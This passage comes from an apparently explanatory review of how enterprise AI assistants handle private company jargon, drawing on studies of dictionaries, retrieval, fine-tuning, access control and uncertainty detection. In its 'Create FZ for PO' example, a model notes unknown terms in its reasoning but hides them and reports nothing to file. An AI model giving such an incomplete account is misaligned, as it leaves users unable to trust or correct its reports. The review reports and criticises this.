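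The quiz is weaker evidence about private terms than these totals suggest. Some questions require company knowledge, such as which tasks the "ACT team" isn't responsible for, but others cover general engineering, such as why chips contain dummy transistors. Even PUC can't be entirely private to Western Digital, since the example question concerns chips from Samsung and Hynix. The researchers also didn't test the dictionary separately from the document summaries, so either could account for much of the improvement. And because the quiz required the models to choose an answer, it didn't test how they respond when a lookup finds nothing, which matters most to someone who wants the assistant to abstain.

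That reply could also make the system abstain needlessly. One quiz question asks for a voltage in DDR3, a public memory standard. If the model lists "DDR3" as jargon and the dictionary covers only company terms, the system as described would refuse a question that the model might answer correctly from its training. A better rule would be to abstain only if the term is missing from the dictionary and has no well-established public meaning that fits the question. But the model could then again misread public acronyms that the organization expands differently.

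In a second experiment, An and colleagues tested the first step, finding the jargon. They inserted between one and five randomly generated abbreviations, such as "KPU" and "MUBO", into template questions. Llama 3 and Mixtral identified all the abbreviations in 70–100% of questions, depending on how many there were, and Shisa did so in 50–100%. Some failures were trivial, such as when Shisa listed the abbreviation correctly but then offered further help. Others were more worrying. When a question asked for the meaning of "GTC", Llama 3 listed both "GTC" and "Good Till Cancelled", supplying a public meaning at the step that should only have flagged the term.

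The models tested are from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. But every term in the experiment was a string of capital letters, the easiest kind of private term to spot. Every question also contained jargon, so the results don't show how often a model flags ordinary words by mistake.

### Where the dictionary can come from

Experts rarely have time to write the thousands of entries the dictionary needs, but Li and colleagues showed in 2018 that software can extract many of them from a company's existing text. Documents in their Microsoft sample rarely explained the acronyms they used, but a single document that explains an acronym is enough to create an entry for it.

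Their software treats a phrase as a possible meaning if its initials match the acronym and the two appear together in at least one company document. It also accepts meanings listed in public sources such as Wikipedia. It then merges variants, such as "Cert Auth" and "Certificate Authority", and estimates how common each meaning is. One of its measures is:

popularity of a meaning = documents containing both that meaning and the acronym / the same count summed over all candidate meanings

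Many correct meanings score zero on this measure because nobody writes them out next to the acronym, so the software also counts how often each phrase appears on its own.

Training a system to choose the right meaning of an acronym in a sentence normally requires examples that people have labeled by hand. Li and colleagues avoided this by finding full phrases in text, such as "Sharepoint Code Analysis", and shortening them, in this case to "Sharepoint CA", so that the correct meaning was already known. They generated 12,500 examples this way to train a model that ranks the possible meanings, mainly by the words around the acronym.

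A second model estimates whether the top-ranked meaning is correct. If that meaning seems doubtful, the system considers the most popular public meaning instead. If that also looks wrong, the system returns nothing, because the researchers considered no answer better than a misleading one. The confidence check made the answers more accurate but also rejected some correct ones. The final check on the public meaning recovered part of that loss.

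The software extracted 5,287 acronyms and 17,258 possible meanings from about 300,000 pages of an internal forum and 6.8 million posts on an internal social network. Five experts reviewed a sample of 2,000 acronym–meaning pairs and judged 94.5% of them valid. The experts also listed every meaning they could think of for 100 acronyms, 230 meanings in total, and the software had found all of them. When the complete system gave an answer, it was right more than 90% of the time.

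Few companies have as much text as Microsoft, and the method solves only part of the problem. It would work for KLR, whose letters are the initials of its full name, but not for codenames or redefined words, which have no initials to match. Someone also has to tell the system which strings are acronyms. And because it finds only the full name, an employee would learn that KLR means "key lane renewal" but not what that involves, though the full name is enough for a second search.

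Choosing among known meanings is risky if the right one isn't on the list. The French national railway, SNCF, included this problem in a competition. *DACE For Railway Acronym Disambiguation* (Hribach, Mechhour and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry. Each item contained a short piece of railway text, an acronym and between 2 and 13 possible meanings. "EP", for example, could be *embranchement particulier* (a private siding), *eaux pluviales* (rainwater) or *entretien professionnel* (a staff career interview), among others. Systems could select none of the options, and in 68 of the 492 training examples (13.8%) none was marked correct.

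The winning system looked up each acronym in a glossary compiled from public railway glossaries, SNCF documents and the training examples. It added the matching entries to the prompt, along with up to six training examples of the same acronym in other texts. When an acronym was missing from the training data and the options closely resembled each other, the system switched to a stricter prompt with an instruction not to invent meanings. Several Claude and Gemini models could vote on the answer.

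The system had an F1 score of 0.907, compared with 0.881 for the runner-up. F1 combines how many of the selected meanings are right with how many of the right meanings are selected. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone scored 0.857 with the standard prompt and 0.894 when the system switched between prompts, so switching improved the score more than voting did.

The result is encouraging for lookup, but it doesn't show how much the glossary helped, because Hribach and colleagues didn't test a version without it. They also don't report a separate score for the items with no correct option, which would be the best measure of abstention. Some of those items may be mislabeled. In one example in the paper, the text spells out EP as *embranchement particulier*, but the answer key marks that option wrong.

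### Searching repeatedly instead of using a dictionary

Newer assistants can sometimes find a definition without a separate dictionary by searching more than once. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system in which a model can search a company's files, look for a phrase within a file and open the file to read more. The model is instructed to search first for any work-related question, including those about company terms and acronyms, and to verify details instead of assuming. Given the KLR question, such a system might find a memo that spells out the name and then search for forms that use it.

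On 150 questions about long financial filings, the system answered 92% correctly, compared with 24% for traditional RAG and 94% for a model given the correct page. The system used nearly eight times as many tokens as a single search. Because the filings were public, the test shows that persistent searching can find facts in long files, but not that it can resolve private terms.

Two design choices could work against abstention. If the model hasn't answered after 15 rounds, the software makes it respond with whatever it has. That is safe only if the model can still reply that it found no definition. Suresh and colleagues also send simple questions to traditional RAG to save time and money. "Which forms do I need before a KLR review?" looks simple, so the system might never run the more thorough search for it.

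A failed search also doesn't prove that no definition exists. Anthropic's *Use enterprise search* describes a feature that lets Claude search a company's connected tools, such as Slack and SharePoint, and cite its sources. Users see results only from material they have permission to open. If the pricing team keeps its glossary in a restricted folder, the assistant could define KLR for a pricing analyst but not for a new hire in another department. The assistant should therefore tell the new hire "I found no definition in the files you can open", not "KLR is undefined". Company search can also miss files that the user is allowed to read.

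The earlier scoring scheme for guessing and asking helps show what the assistant should do when a search fails to find a definition. Suppose a search finds the definition 40% of the time, the assistant then answers correctly 97% of the time, and a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good. An answer based on a definition is then worth 0.97 − 0.03 × 3 = 0.88 on average. If the assistant always recognizes a failed search and abstains, which scores zero, the policy is worth 0.4 × 0.88, or about 0.35.

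If the user probably knows the term, asking was worth 0.70 in the earlier example. Searching first and asking if the search finds nothing is then worth about 0.77, more than twice as much as searching and abstaining. If the user probably doesn't know the term, asking was worth −0.10, and abstaining after a failed search is slightly better. The strict version of this view therefore seems to go too far, because the case for looking a term up first is much stronger than the case for refusing to ask the user afterward. This comparison uses invented numbers and assumes that searching has no downside.

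### When the definition is out of date

One objection to relying on records is that definitions change. Suppose the freight company reorganizes and KLR comes to mean "key lease review". If nobody updates the dictionary, the assistant will give the old meaning and cite a company source for it, which may make the error more convincing than a guess. Abstaining when a search finds nothing doesn't prevent this error, because the search finds the old definition. Partly for this reason, *StaleBench* (2026), a test of how AI systems handle changing facts, counts stale answers separately from failed searches.

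Searching the original documents doesn't solve the problem. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) gives the example of two notes, one saying that a service runs on port 8000 and a later one saying port 8080. A search about the port finds both, because search software ranks passages by their similarity to the question. The study found that a note contradicting an earlier one was, on average, more similar to it than a note restating it in different words. Changing one number alters less of the text than rephrasing the sentence. Search software therefore can't use similarity to tell updates from repeats.

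The study's solution is to store each fact under its subject and the relation it describes, so that a new value replaces the old one. A dictionary works much like this, with one entry for what KLR stands for, but someone still has to enter the new meaning. Software that extracts meanings from documents, as Li and colleagues' system does, can be rerun periodically. If it ranks meanings partly by how often they appear, though, years of old messages could keep the old meaning ranked first long after staff have stopped using it.

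Deleting the old entry would cause a different problem, because an employee reading a memo from before the reorganization needs the old meaning. One approach *StaleBench* tests is to keep the old fact but mark it as no longer valid. For a dictionary, this would mean dating each entry and comparing its date with the document's.

When an organization's vocabulary changes, its records can be easier to update than a model's trained-in knowledge. *Rationale-Augmented Retrieval with Constrained LLM Re-Ranking for Task Discovery* (2025), on helping staff find the right tool in large software systems, lists "rapid terminological drift" as a barrier to using trained models because it quickly makes them outdated. Correcting a dictionary entry takes a minute once somebody notices it is wrong, though an error nobody notices will remain.

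### Redefined words that trigger no search

The more serious objection is that an assistant may never look up a word that seems familiar. *Privacy Artifact ConnecTor (PACT)* (2025) proposes an assistant for privacy compliance that searches for a codename such as "FOO module" if it "does not recognize" the name. This rule works for opaque codes, but it would not trigger a search if a distributor asked about reporting misuse of the "Trademarks", because every word in that question is familiar.

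Telling the assistant to run a search for every work question, as Suresh and colleagues do, helps only partly, because the search may return the clause about reporting misuse without the definition in Exhibit A. In Wu and Xiao's retrieval experiments on contracts, the search returned the relevant definition only 29–44% of the time.

For these words, the simple matching that An and colleagues rejected has an advantage, because software can compare every word and phrase in a question with the dictionary, whether or not the model flags them as unusual. "Qualified opportunity" would trigger a lookup just as reliably as KLR. A company could use matching for familiar-looking terms already in the dictionary and a language model for typos and unknown codes.

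A dictionary full of common words would match almost every question, and the assistant would have to decide each time whether the user meant the special sense. Contracts are harder because a term like "Trademarks" can mean different things in different agreements. For contracts, software that automatically supplies the contract's own definitions with any clause it retrieves would be more useful than a company-wide dictionary. For words used across the company, matching can find only terms that a person or an earlier search of the company's text has already added to the dictionary.

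## The case for teaching the assistant the vocabulary beforehand

A dictionary lookup helps only when something triggers it, and a familiar word such as "Trademarks" may not. People who favor teaching the vocabulary beforehand want the assistant to start each conversation already knowing the organization's terms, as an employee does after a few months. It would then read "qualified opportunity" in the company's sense without first having to suspect that the phrase has a special meaning there.

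Knowing a term's full name could also improve the assistant's first search. Search software often turns text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings. *RAGSmith* (2025), a study of how to combine retrieval methods, notes that general-purpose embeddings cover internal acronyms and codenames poorly.

A company can supply the vocabulary in four main ways. It can write a glossary into the assistant's standing instructions, let software build a memory from past work, fine-tune the model on internal documents, or attach a small specialist model that passes its knowledge to the assistant as numbers instead of text.

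### A standing glossary

A glossary in the standing instructions gives the model every definition before the employee types anything. Anyone can read an entry, and a correction takes effect in the next conversation.

The main limit is size, because the model has to process the whole glossary with every request. At 20 tokens an entry, 300 terms take 6,000 tokens, which is manageable. The 17,258 possible meanings that software extracted from Microsoft's internal text in 2018 would take about 345,000. A large company therefore has to choose which terms to include. The most useful entries are ordinary words the company has redefined and public acronyms to which it gives private meanings, since the assistant is least likely to look those up. Unfamiliar terms such as KLR can stay in a searchable dictionary.

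Little direct evidence exists on standing glossaries. Hribach and colleagues' railway system adds only the entries for the acronym in question to the prompt. They warn that if most of the examples in a prompt use one meaning of an acronym, the model tends to default to that meaning, so their system balances the examples. A standing glossary with one meaning per acronym could have a similar effect. An assistant that has read "KLR: key lane renewal" might apply it to a customer's document in which KLR means something else.

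### The "Create FZ for PO" email

Some terms are missing from glossaries because nobody writes them down. *X-SYNTH*, the source of the "FZ" example, describes a system that works out such terms from records of what staff do on their computers. All three authors work for Workfabric AI, the company behind the system.

In the study's main example, a seller named Kev receives an email with the subject "Create FZ for PO" and a contract attached. Claude Opus 4.6 had the record of Kev's recent activity and had to propose any sales opportunities Kev should file. It followed the account history and the email thread. In its reasoning it marked FZ as unknown: "Is it a document type? A system? A process step?" It also couldn't tell whether PO meant "purchase order", "project owner" or something specific to the team. Its answer was "No new leads or business opportunities are to be filed."

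With X-SYNTH, the same model had access to 47 earlier interactions. The system inferred from these that FZ meant "Formal Zone", the sales platform's name for a record of a new opportunity. Earlier messages from the same sender indicated that PO meant "purchase order". The system recommended filing a new opportunity with the details in the contract, as the email had asked Kev to do.

Without that help, the model noticed both gaps but mentioned neither in its answer. Anyone who read only the answer would assume that it had understood the email and found nothing to file. If it had written "This may be an opportunity, but I don't know what FZ means," Kev could have settled the matter in seconds. So an assistant may recognize an unfamiliar term and still not tell the user, and it can't ask about the term or guess openly unless it does. The task's format was partly to blame, because it called for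 zero or more leads and had no place for questions. An empty list was the closest the model could come to abstaining. This is also a single case, chosen to illustrate the advantage of the study's system.

The wider study recorded five sales staff at a Fortune 500 company for 25 working days each, capturing on-screen text, actions and time spent across roughly 1,000 interactions per person per day. The researchers removed 210 opportunity filings that sellers had made and tested whether each system could propose them from the preceding activity. They added 92 stretches of routine work that led to no filing. X-SYNTH keeps a rolling profile of each person's habits and uses it and the content of the request to choose which emails, messages and documents the model sees.

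| System | Opportunities found (of 210) | False leads | False share of proposed leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0 | 40 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini with X-SYNTH | 120 | 6 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 20 | 50 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with X-SYNTH | 130 | 30 | 19% |

The last column follows from the counts. The abstract instead gives Opus 4.6 alone a false-lead rate of 90.5%, but that figure is the share of real opportunities it missed.

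The improvement is large either way, but it doesn't measure the value of vocabulary. *X-SYNTH* attributes much of the gap to company terms without separating their effect from the system's other advantages. In one example, the unaided model saw one day of activity while the system drew on four days. The study also didn't compare the system with ordinary search or a glossary. A one-line glossary entry, "FZ: Formal Zone, a record of a new sales opportunity", might have been enough for Kev's email.

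A meaning inferred from past work is still a guess, and a weak one if the system has seen the term only twice.

### Fine-tuning on internal documents

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, specialized set of text. It changes the parameters, so the company's vocabulary becomes trained-in knowledge. Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Wnuan*, adapted Qwen3-32B, an open model, to the documents of one enterprise, apparently the Beijing heating company that employs one of them. The process had three stages:

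1. Software turned the documents into about 221,000 questions with answers.
2. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these and on about 107,000 general examples, which they included to preserve its other abilities.
3. They collected the 56,147 questions that the model still got wrong and applied reinforcement learning. The model wrote five answers to each question, another model scored them, and training made the better answers more likely.

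They then tested the model on 707 questions about the company, with and without retrieval. The table shows the share of answers that were correct or partly correct.

| Stage | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.8% | 73.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 80.1% | 76.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 81.8% |

The share of answers containing unsupported facts fell from 65.9% to 15.7%. (The true figures may be higher. In a sample that an expert checked, the automatic judges missed about a third of such answers.)

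This is good evidence that training can teach a model a company's facts. The fully trained model did much better from memory than the original did with retrieval, although the retrieval was just a basic search that returned five passages. Two details weaken the result for private terms. GPT-5.4 reached 67.8% without seeing the documents, so many of the questions evidently didn't depend on private knowledge. And although the researchers removed exact copies of the test questions from the training data, 458 of the 707 still had a very similar counterpart there. The test therefore measures how well the model retained what it was taught and doesn't show how it would handle a codename it never saw.

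Training also lowered the model's average on three general benchmarks by 5.2 points, and the decline in the last stage was in following instructions. That could matter to a company that relies on an instruction such as "Ask if you don't recognize a term."

### What new facts do to old ones

The best-known objection to fine-tuning dates from 2024. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted trivia questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer them. A fact counted as unknown if the model never produced it in repeated attempts. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown ones more slowly, and as it did so it got more of the other questions wrong:

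accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer in training, and U is the same share for unknown facts. The predicted accuracy on the test questions is 44.2% if the model learns a training set of entirely known facts, and 28.6% if it learns one of entirely unknown facts.

Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts. When every fact in the training set was new to the model, early stopping left it 95.6% accurate on the facts it had originally known best, compared with 55.8% after training to completion. Early stopping suits a company that wants to teach a style of answering, but it is little use to one that wants the model to learn 500 definitions.

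*Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists later studies that observed the same effect in long answers and at the level of single claims. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on invented biographies with four types of fact, such as a person's university. When every fact of one type was new, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Even a small amount of new material did serious damage if the training data contained no known facts of the same type. A glossary of private terms could well have this effect, since every definition in it is new. Adding a few known facts late in training reduced the harm, so a company might try ending the training with public acronyms that the model already knows.

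The most useful follow-up for private terms is *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers reproduced the effect in small models, which lost about 15 points of accuracy on facts they had already learned. They then added self-distillation, which keeps a frozen copy of the model from early in training and penalizes the new version when its predictions drift from the copy's. The loss shrank to about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as without it. This weakens the 2024 objection considerably, at least for models of up to 8 billion parameters.

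Kaplan and colleagues also found that the damage depends on what the new names look like. They taught a model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the realistic names cost 39 points of accuracy on real places and the identifiers at most 4. Their explanation is roughly:

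disturbance to an old fact = strength of the update × overlap between the new and old names

Overlap here means similarity in the model's internal representations. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model toward placing Milan there too, because it represents both as cities. If definitions work the same way, opaque codes should be the safest terms to teach and redefined words the riskiest, since "Trademarks" in the contract and "trademarks" in general are nearly the same word. Teaching beforehand would also help most with redefined words.

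None of these experiments tests whether teaching a model a company's vocabulary makes it more likely to invent meanings for company terms it wasn't taught. A company would want to know this because new projects bring codenames that the model hasn't learned.

### Passing on knowledge without text

*Generation-Augmented Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the main model's parameters unchanged and instead trains a much smaller model, first on a field's documents and then on questions and answers from that field. When a user asks a question, the small model writes background text that the main model never receives. Software compresses the small model's internal states during this writing into four vectors, or lists of numbers. A trained converter turns these into the form the main model uses to represent words and inserts them into four reserved places in the prompt. A router compares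 each question with earlier ones to decide whether the small model is needed.

Tests of the method used scientific papers about catalytic materials and about adjuvants, the ingredients that strengthen a vaccine's effect. The main model was Qwen3-8B, and GPT-4o graded the answers out of 10.

| System | Materials | Adjuvants |
|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 6.08 | 5.61 |
| RAG | 6.75 | 6.04 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 7.92 | 6.72 |
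| Generation-Augmented Generation | 8.40 | 7.19 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less computation because it trains only a small set of added parameters. It lowered the average score on general-knowledge tests from 42% to 38%, while the new method left it at 42%. Full fine-tuning scored slightly higher than the new method on similarity to the reference answers.

The new method outperforms RAG partly because it was trained on thousands of example answers from each field, whereas the RAG system only received passages. Its advantage over LoRA, which was also trained on examples, is much smaller.

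It is also unclear how well the method would handle private terms. In one example, the RAG system was asked about the adjuvant AbISCO-300, retrieved passages about AbISCO-100, and in effect declined to answer. Li, Chen and colleagues present this as a failure of retrieval, but declining would be correct if the search had missed the definition of a codename. In another case, their method gave a size in the wrong unit, which RAG can avoid by copying the figure from a passage. An acronym's expansion must also be exact, and nobody can check it by reading the four vectors. The router separated catalysis from trivia almost perfectly, but it could also have trouble with private terms, because a question about "Trademarks" looks like a general one.

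### When terms change or teams disagree

If KLR comes to mean "key lease review", a fine-tuned model keeps the old meaning until the company trains it again. Shi and colleagues used 32 processors for the fine-tuning stage alone, and they didn't test facts that change. A company could have the assistant search for the current definition, but retrieval made the trained model less accurate in their study. With Generation-Augmented Generation, the company would need to update only the small model and its connection to the main one. A memory built from recent work would eventually pick up the new meaning without anyone's help.

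The legal department might also use KLR, for its "key litigation register". A glossary can list both meanings by team, but this only helps if the assistant can identify the user's team. A personal memory like X-SYNTH's can infer the pricing meaning from a pricing analyst's history, but it would mislead the same analyst reading a memo from legal. Fine-tuning puts both meanings into one model, and as *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) points out, nothing built into a model identifies who is asking.

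### Who may learn a codename

Some private terms are secret even within the company. Suppose "Heron" is the codename for the freight company's plan to buy a competitor, and only five executives know. Search software can check whether an employee has permission to open the Heron file. If the company fine-tunes a shared model on that file, the model can reveal the plan without opening the file, so the permission check no longer protects it. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) warns that a model that doesn't account for users' roles may give a chief executive and a researcher the same answer.

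Instructing the model to keep the secret is unreliable. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* cites a test in which GPT-4.1 struggled to follow several interacting access rules. Newer models may do better, but Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, argue that instructions and output filters can only make leaks less likely. A model can also reveal a secret in a paraphrase that no filter recognizes. The researchers propose allowing a person to use a fine-tuned model only if they have permission to read every document in its training data.

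Under the rule, a model that more people can use may have fewer documents to train on. Suppose the freight company has 400 employees and 2,000 documents that all of them can open, plus 300 that only the 30 people in pricing can open. A company-wide model can train on the 2,000 documents, which gives 800,000 permitted pairs of person and document. A pricing model can train on all 2,300, but only 30 people may use it, which gives 69,000 pairs. If the administrator doesn't specify a group, the method that Bhatt and colleagues propose looks for the combination with the most pairs, which here is the company-wide model. That model would be safe to share but would never learn a term that appears only in pricing's documents. Microsoft uses an early version of this method in Copilot Tuning, a product that lets companies fine-tune models on their own data.

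A company could also train a separate add-on for each level of permission, an approach that *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Every change in permissions might then require more training.

The same caution applies to a standing glossary, since the assistant can repeat any entry to any user, and to a memory that combines several people's work. The freight company therefore has to keep Heron out of everything its staff share. When an employee outside the group of five sees the name in a stray email and asks about it, the assistant will have no definition, even if the company has taught it all its other terms.

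## Whether a model can tell that a definition is missing

However a company supplies its vocabulary, some terms will be missing, as Heron is for everyone outside the group of five. The assistant must notice that it doesn't know a term before it can guess openly, ask, search or abstain. Wu and Xiao's experiments come closest to testing this for private terms. They distinguish a model's ability to follow a definition in the prompt from its ability to recognize that one is missing.

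Some models follow definitions very well. Wu and Xiao tested models on 1,244 human-written items that each give a word a new meaning in the prompt. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63%. So when one of the GPT models misreads a redefined word without its definition, the reason is probably not that it can't apply definitions.

### Questions with and without the definition

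Wu and Xiao built four sets of multiple-choice questions. Each question has four options and tests a consequence of what a term means in its source.

- 761 questions use a made-up vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Before generating any text, Wu and Xiao decided whether each term would be a redefined common word, an invented word or a word in its usual meaning.
- 1,500 questions come from commercial contracts.
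- 1,391 come from 35 Reddit communities that keep glossaries of their own terms.
- 379 come from the documentation of a decentralized exchange, a cryptocurrency market that runs on software without a central operator.

Three models took part, though not every model answered every set. Each answered its questions once without the definition and once with it. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-6 Astra both answered 456 of the questions on the made-up vocabulary, with these error rates when the definition was missing:

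| Kind of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Redefined common word | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Word in its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Both models did worse on redefined words than on invented ones, even though invented words are the least familiar of the three. An invented word has no usual meaning to mislead the model, so the model has to work from the surrounding text, which evidently helps. (Choosing at random among four options would give an error rate of 75%.) A redefined word already has a meaning that fits the sentence, so nothing prompts the model to look further. Wu and Xiao consider the results consistent with this explanation, but the error rates alone don't prove it.

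GPT-6 Astra, the stronger model, also had its smallest advantage over DeepSeek on redefined words. It made 57 errors on these, versus DeepSeek's 69. On invented words it made 20 versus 40, and on words in their usual meaning, 6 versus 21. A more capable model may read the context better, but it still can't read a definition that the context doesn't include.

The 44% comes from questions written to test the boundary between the usual and the local meaning, where someone relying on the usual meaning is most likely to go wrong, so it does not measure how often a model would misread redefined words at work. For example, a distributor who asks when the agreement expires would get the same answer under either meaning of "Trademarks". Wu and Xiao estimate that GPT-5.6 Terra errs on 13% of the contract questions without definitions.

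### Repeated answers and stated confidence

If a model's wrong answers came with signs of uncertainty, the assistant could look up a definition whenever those signs appeared. Developers often test for uncertainty by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers differ. Wu and Xiao recorded DeepSeek V4 Flash's most likely answer to each of the 761 questions, then drew ten more for each with some randomness. They also had the model state its confidence.

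| Kind of word | First answer wrong | Same wrong answer all ten times | Wrong after a majority vote | AUROC of disagreement | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefined | 168 of 461 | 74 | 110 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Invented | 40 of 158 | 12 | 23 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Usual meaning | 21 of 142 | 7 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| All | 229 of 761 | 93 | 142 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The fourth column counts the initial errors that survive when the ten later answers are put to a vote. AUROC is the chance that a warning signal ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. (The AUROC figures come from the smaller set of 456 questions.)

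Neither signal helps much on redefined words. Stated confidence looks slightly worse than chance, but the margin of error, 0.38 to 0.55, includes chance. On invented words, stated confidence was moderately informative. This would make sense if a model can sometimes tell that it has never seen "KLR" but not that "Trademarks" has a special meaning. It also fits the Golden-Retriever experiment, in which models found most invented abbreviations when told to look for jargon.

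On 61 of the 229 questions, the first answer was wrong but all ten later answers were right. If the first answer was the most likely one, it should have turned up again at least occasionally. Wu and Xiao don't explain this. The first and later answers may have come from slightly different conditions. If so, the exact share of repeated errors is less certain than it looks.

Wu and Xiao also tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI that reports its confidence with each answer. Without definitions, the AUROC of Jev's confidence was 0.64 on both the made-up vocabulary and a set of contract questions. When the prompt explained the term, the AUROC rose to 0.82 on the made-up vocabulary and 0.87 on the contract questions. Confidence seems to be a better guide once the model has the information it needs, although the explanations also changed which questions Jev got wrong.

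A second model's opinion is of limited help because two models can make the same mistakes. Of the questions with made-up vocabulary that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, DeepSeek V4 Flash also got 78% wrong. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the figure would be about 29%.

Agreement among a model's answers is weak evidence on other subjects too. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied errors that a model repeats every time it answers. These errors were as common or more common in larger models, and four kinds of error detection all had clear limits in catching them. One such method, semantic entropy, groups a model's answers by meaning and measures how much they vary. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on repeated errors and 0.88 on inconsistent ones.

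Althoubi then compared two sizes of the open model Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off, using mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when the model reasoned first. On one mathematics test, the smaller model's chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also made wrong answers less frequent, so it is still worthwhile in mathematics. With a private term, an assistant that reasons first might settle more consistently on "key liability and risk" without being right more often.

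### Asking about the term itself

Asking a model directly may reveal more than measuring its confidence. Wu and Xiao asked a model whether each term had a special use in its source, without showing it the test questions. For the made-up vocabulary, the replies separated redefined words from ordinary ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98). This is the study's most encouraging result on whether models can notice redefined words, but Wu and Xiao had designed those words to differ sharply from ordinary usage.

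The model classed 186 of 217 glossary terms from Reddit as having a special use. Giving it the community's definition corrected a wrong answer on 29% of questions about those terms and 27% of questions about the other 31, so the labels barely predicted where the model needed help. An assistant that looked up every term it classed as special would look up 86% of them, which may be acceptable if lookups are quick.

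*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) offers one explanation of why models don't ask for clarification unprompted. It distinguishes world ambiguity, the number of correct answers a question allows, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers that a particular model knows. Its example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that knows only the later film has just one answer, so it has no reason to ask which film the user means.

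Tang and colleagues estimate what a model knows by having it list plausible answers and write a more specific question to match each one. The model then answers each specific question several times, and an answer counts only if the model reliably repeats it. The number of answers that count helps to decide whether the model should answer, ask for clarification or abstain.

Applied to private terms, this method would probably leave no answer for KLR and one for "Trademarks", so the assistant would abstain on KLR and give "Trademarks" its usual meaning. A model might still take the capital T as a hint that the term is defined, but this wouldn't affect the result because the method counts only readings that the model can turn into answers.

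Even a model that recognizes a gap may not act on it. Tang and colleagues cite research by Su and Cardie in which models often identified a question as ambiguous when asked whether it was, but answered it anyway in ordinary use. The same happened with FZ in the "Create FZ for PO" email.

### What a definition repairs

Wu and Xiao gave DeepSeek V4 Flash three kinds of help with the 761 questions: the source definition, a short explanation that a model had written from the source, and an explanation that DeepSeek wrote itself, knowing the field but not the source.

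| Text in the prompt | Accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | – | – |
| Source definition | 97% | 209 | 6 |
| Explanation written from the source | 95% | 196 | 6 |
| The model's own explanation | 71% | 86 | 79 |

Telling a model to work out what a term means before answering therefore helps little if it can draw only on what it learned in training, because this corrects some answers but makes nearly as many correct ones wrong.

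The source definition could help partly because a model can match its words to words in one of the options. Wu and Xiao looked separately at 180 questions where word overlap didn't single out an option. On these questions, the source definition still raised accuracy from 62% to 91%, while the model's own explanation lowered it to 54%.

The gain was much smaller for the 1,500 contract questions. Adding the contract's definition raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy from 79% to 84%. It corrected 163 of the original 320 errors, leaving 157, but also made 83 right answers wrong. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract. One question, for example, depended on an exhibit that was redacted before the contract became public. Other questions were defective.

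Accuracy improved much more on a separate set of 671 contract questions that Wu and Xiao built, rising from 77% to 98% with the contract's original wording and to 90% with a rewritten explanation. The two sets differ in too many ways to tell why. The original entry also did better than a rewritten one on the Reddit glossary questions (93% against 79%). Companies that build a dictionary from existing documents would do well to keep the original text and a link to its source.

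Because searches returned the relevant definition less than half the time, Wu and Xiao also tried supplying definitions automatically. In a test with 1,200 contract questions, software detected defined terms and added all matching definitions to the retrieved passages. Accuracy rose from 82% to 88%. This approach is attractive for redefined words because it doesn't depend on the model detecting that a definition is missing.

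They also tried contrastive decoding, which pushes a model to rely more on the supplied text and less on what it learned in training. This lowered one model's accuracy by 2.8 points when the prompt contained only the retrieved passages, which often lacked the definition.

### Using a small model to find hard questions

A company that wants to test its assistant needs to find the questions it is likely to get wrong. Wu and Xiao did this with a small open model that reads each question without the definition and assigns a probability to each option. The score is:

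risk = 1 − probability that the small model gives to the correct answer

If the small model gives 90% to "yes, report the similar name" and 4% to the correct answer, "no", the risk is 0.96. The idea is that if the small model gives a wrong option a high probability, larger models may too.

With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the score ranked DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors on the made-up vocabulary with an AUROC of 0.85 and GPT-6 Astra's with 0.81. For DeepSeek's errors, the half-billion-parameter version reached 0.70 and the 14-billion-parameter version reached 0.87. A term's frequency or rarity did no better than 0.63 on any question set.

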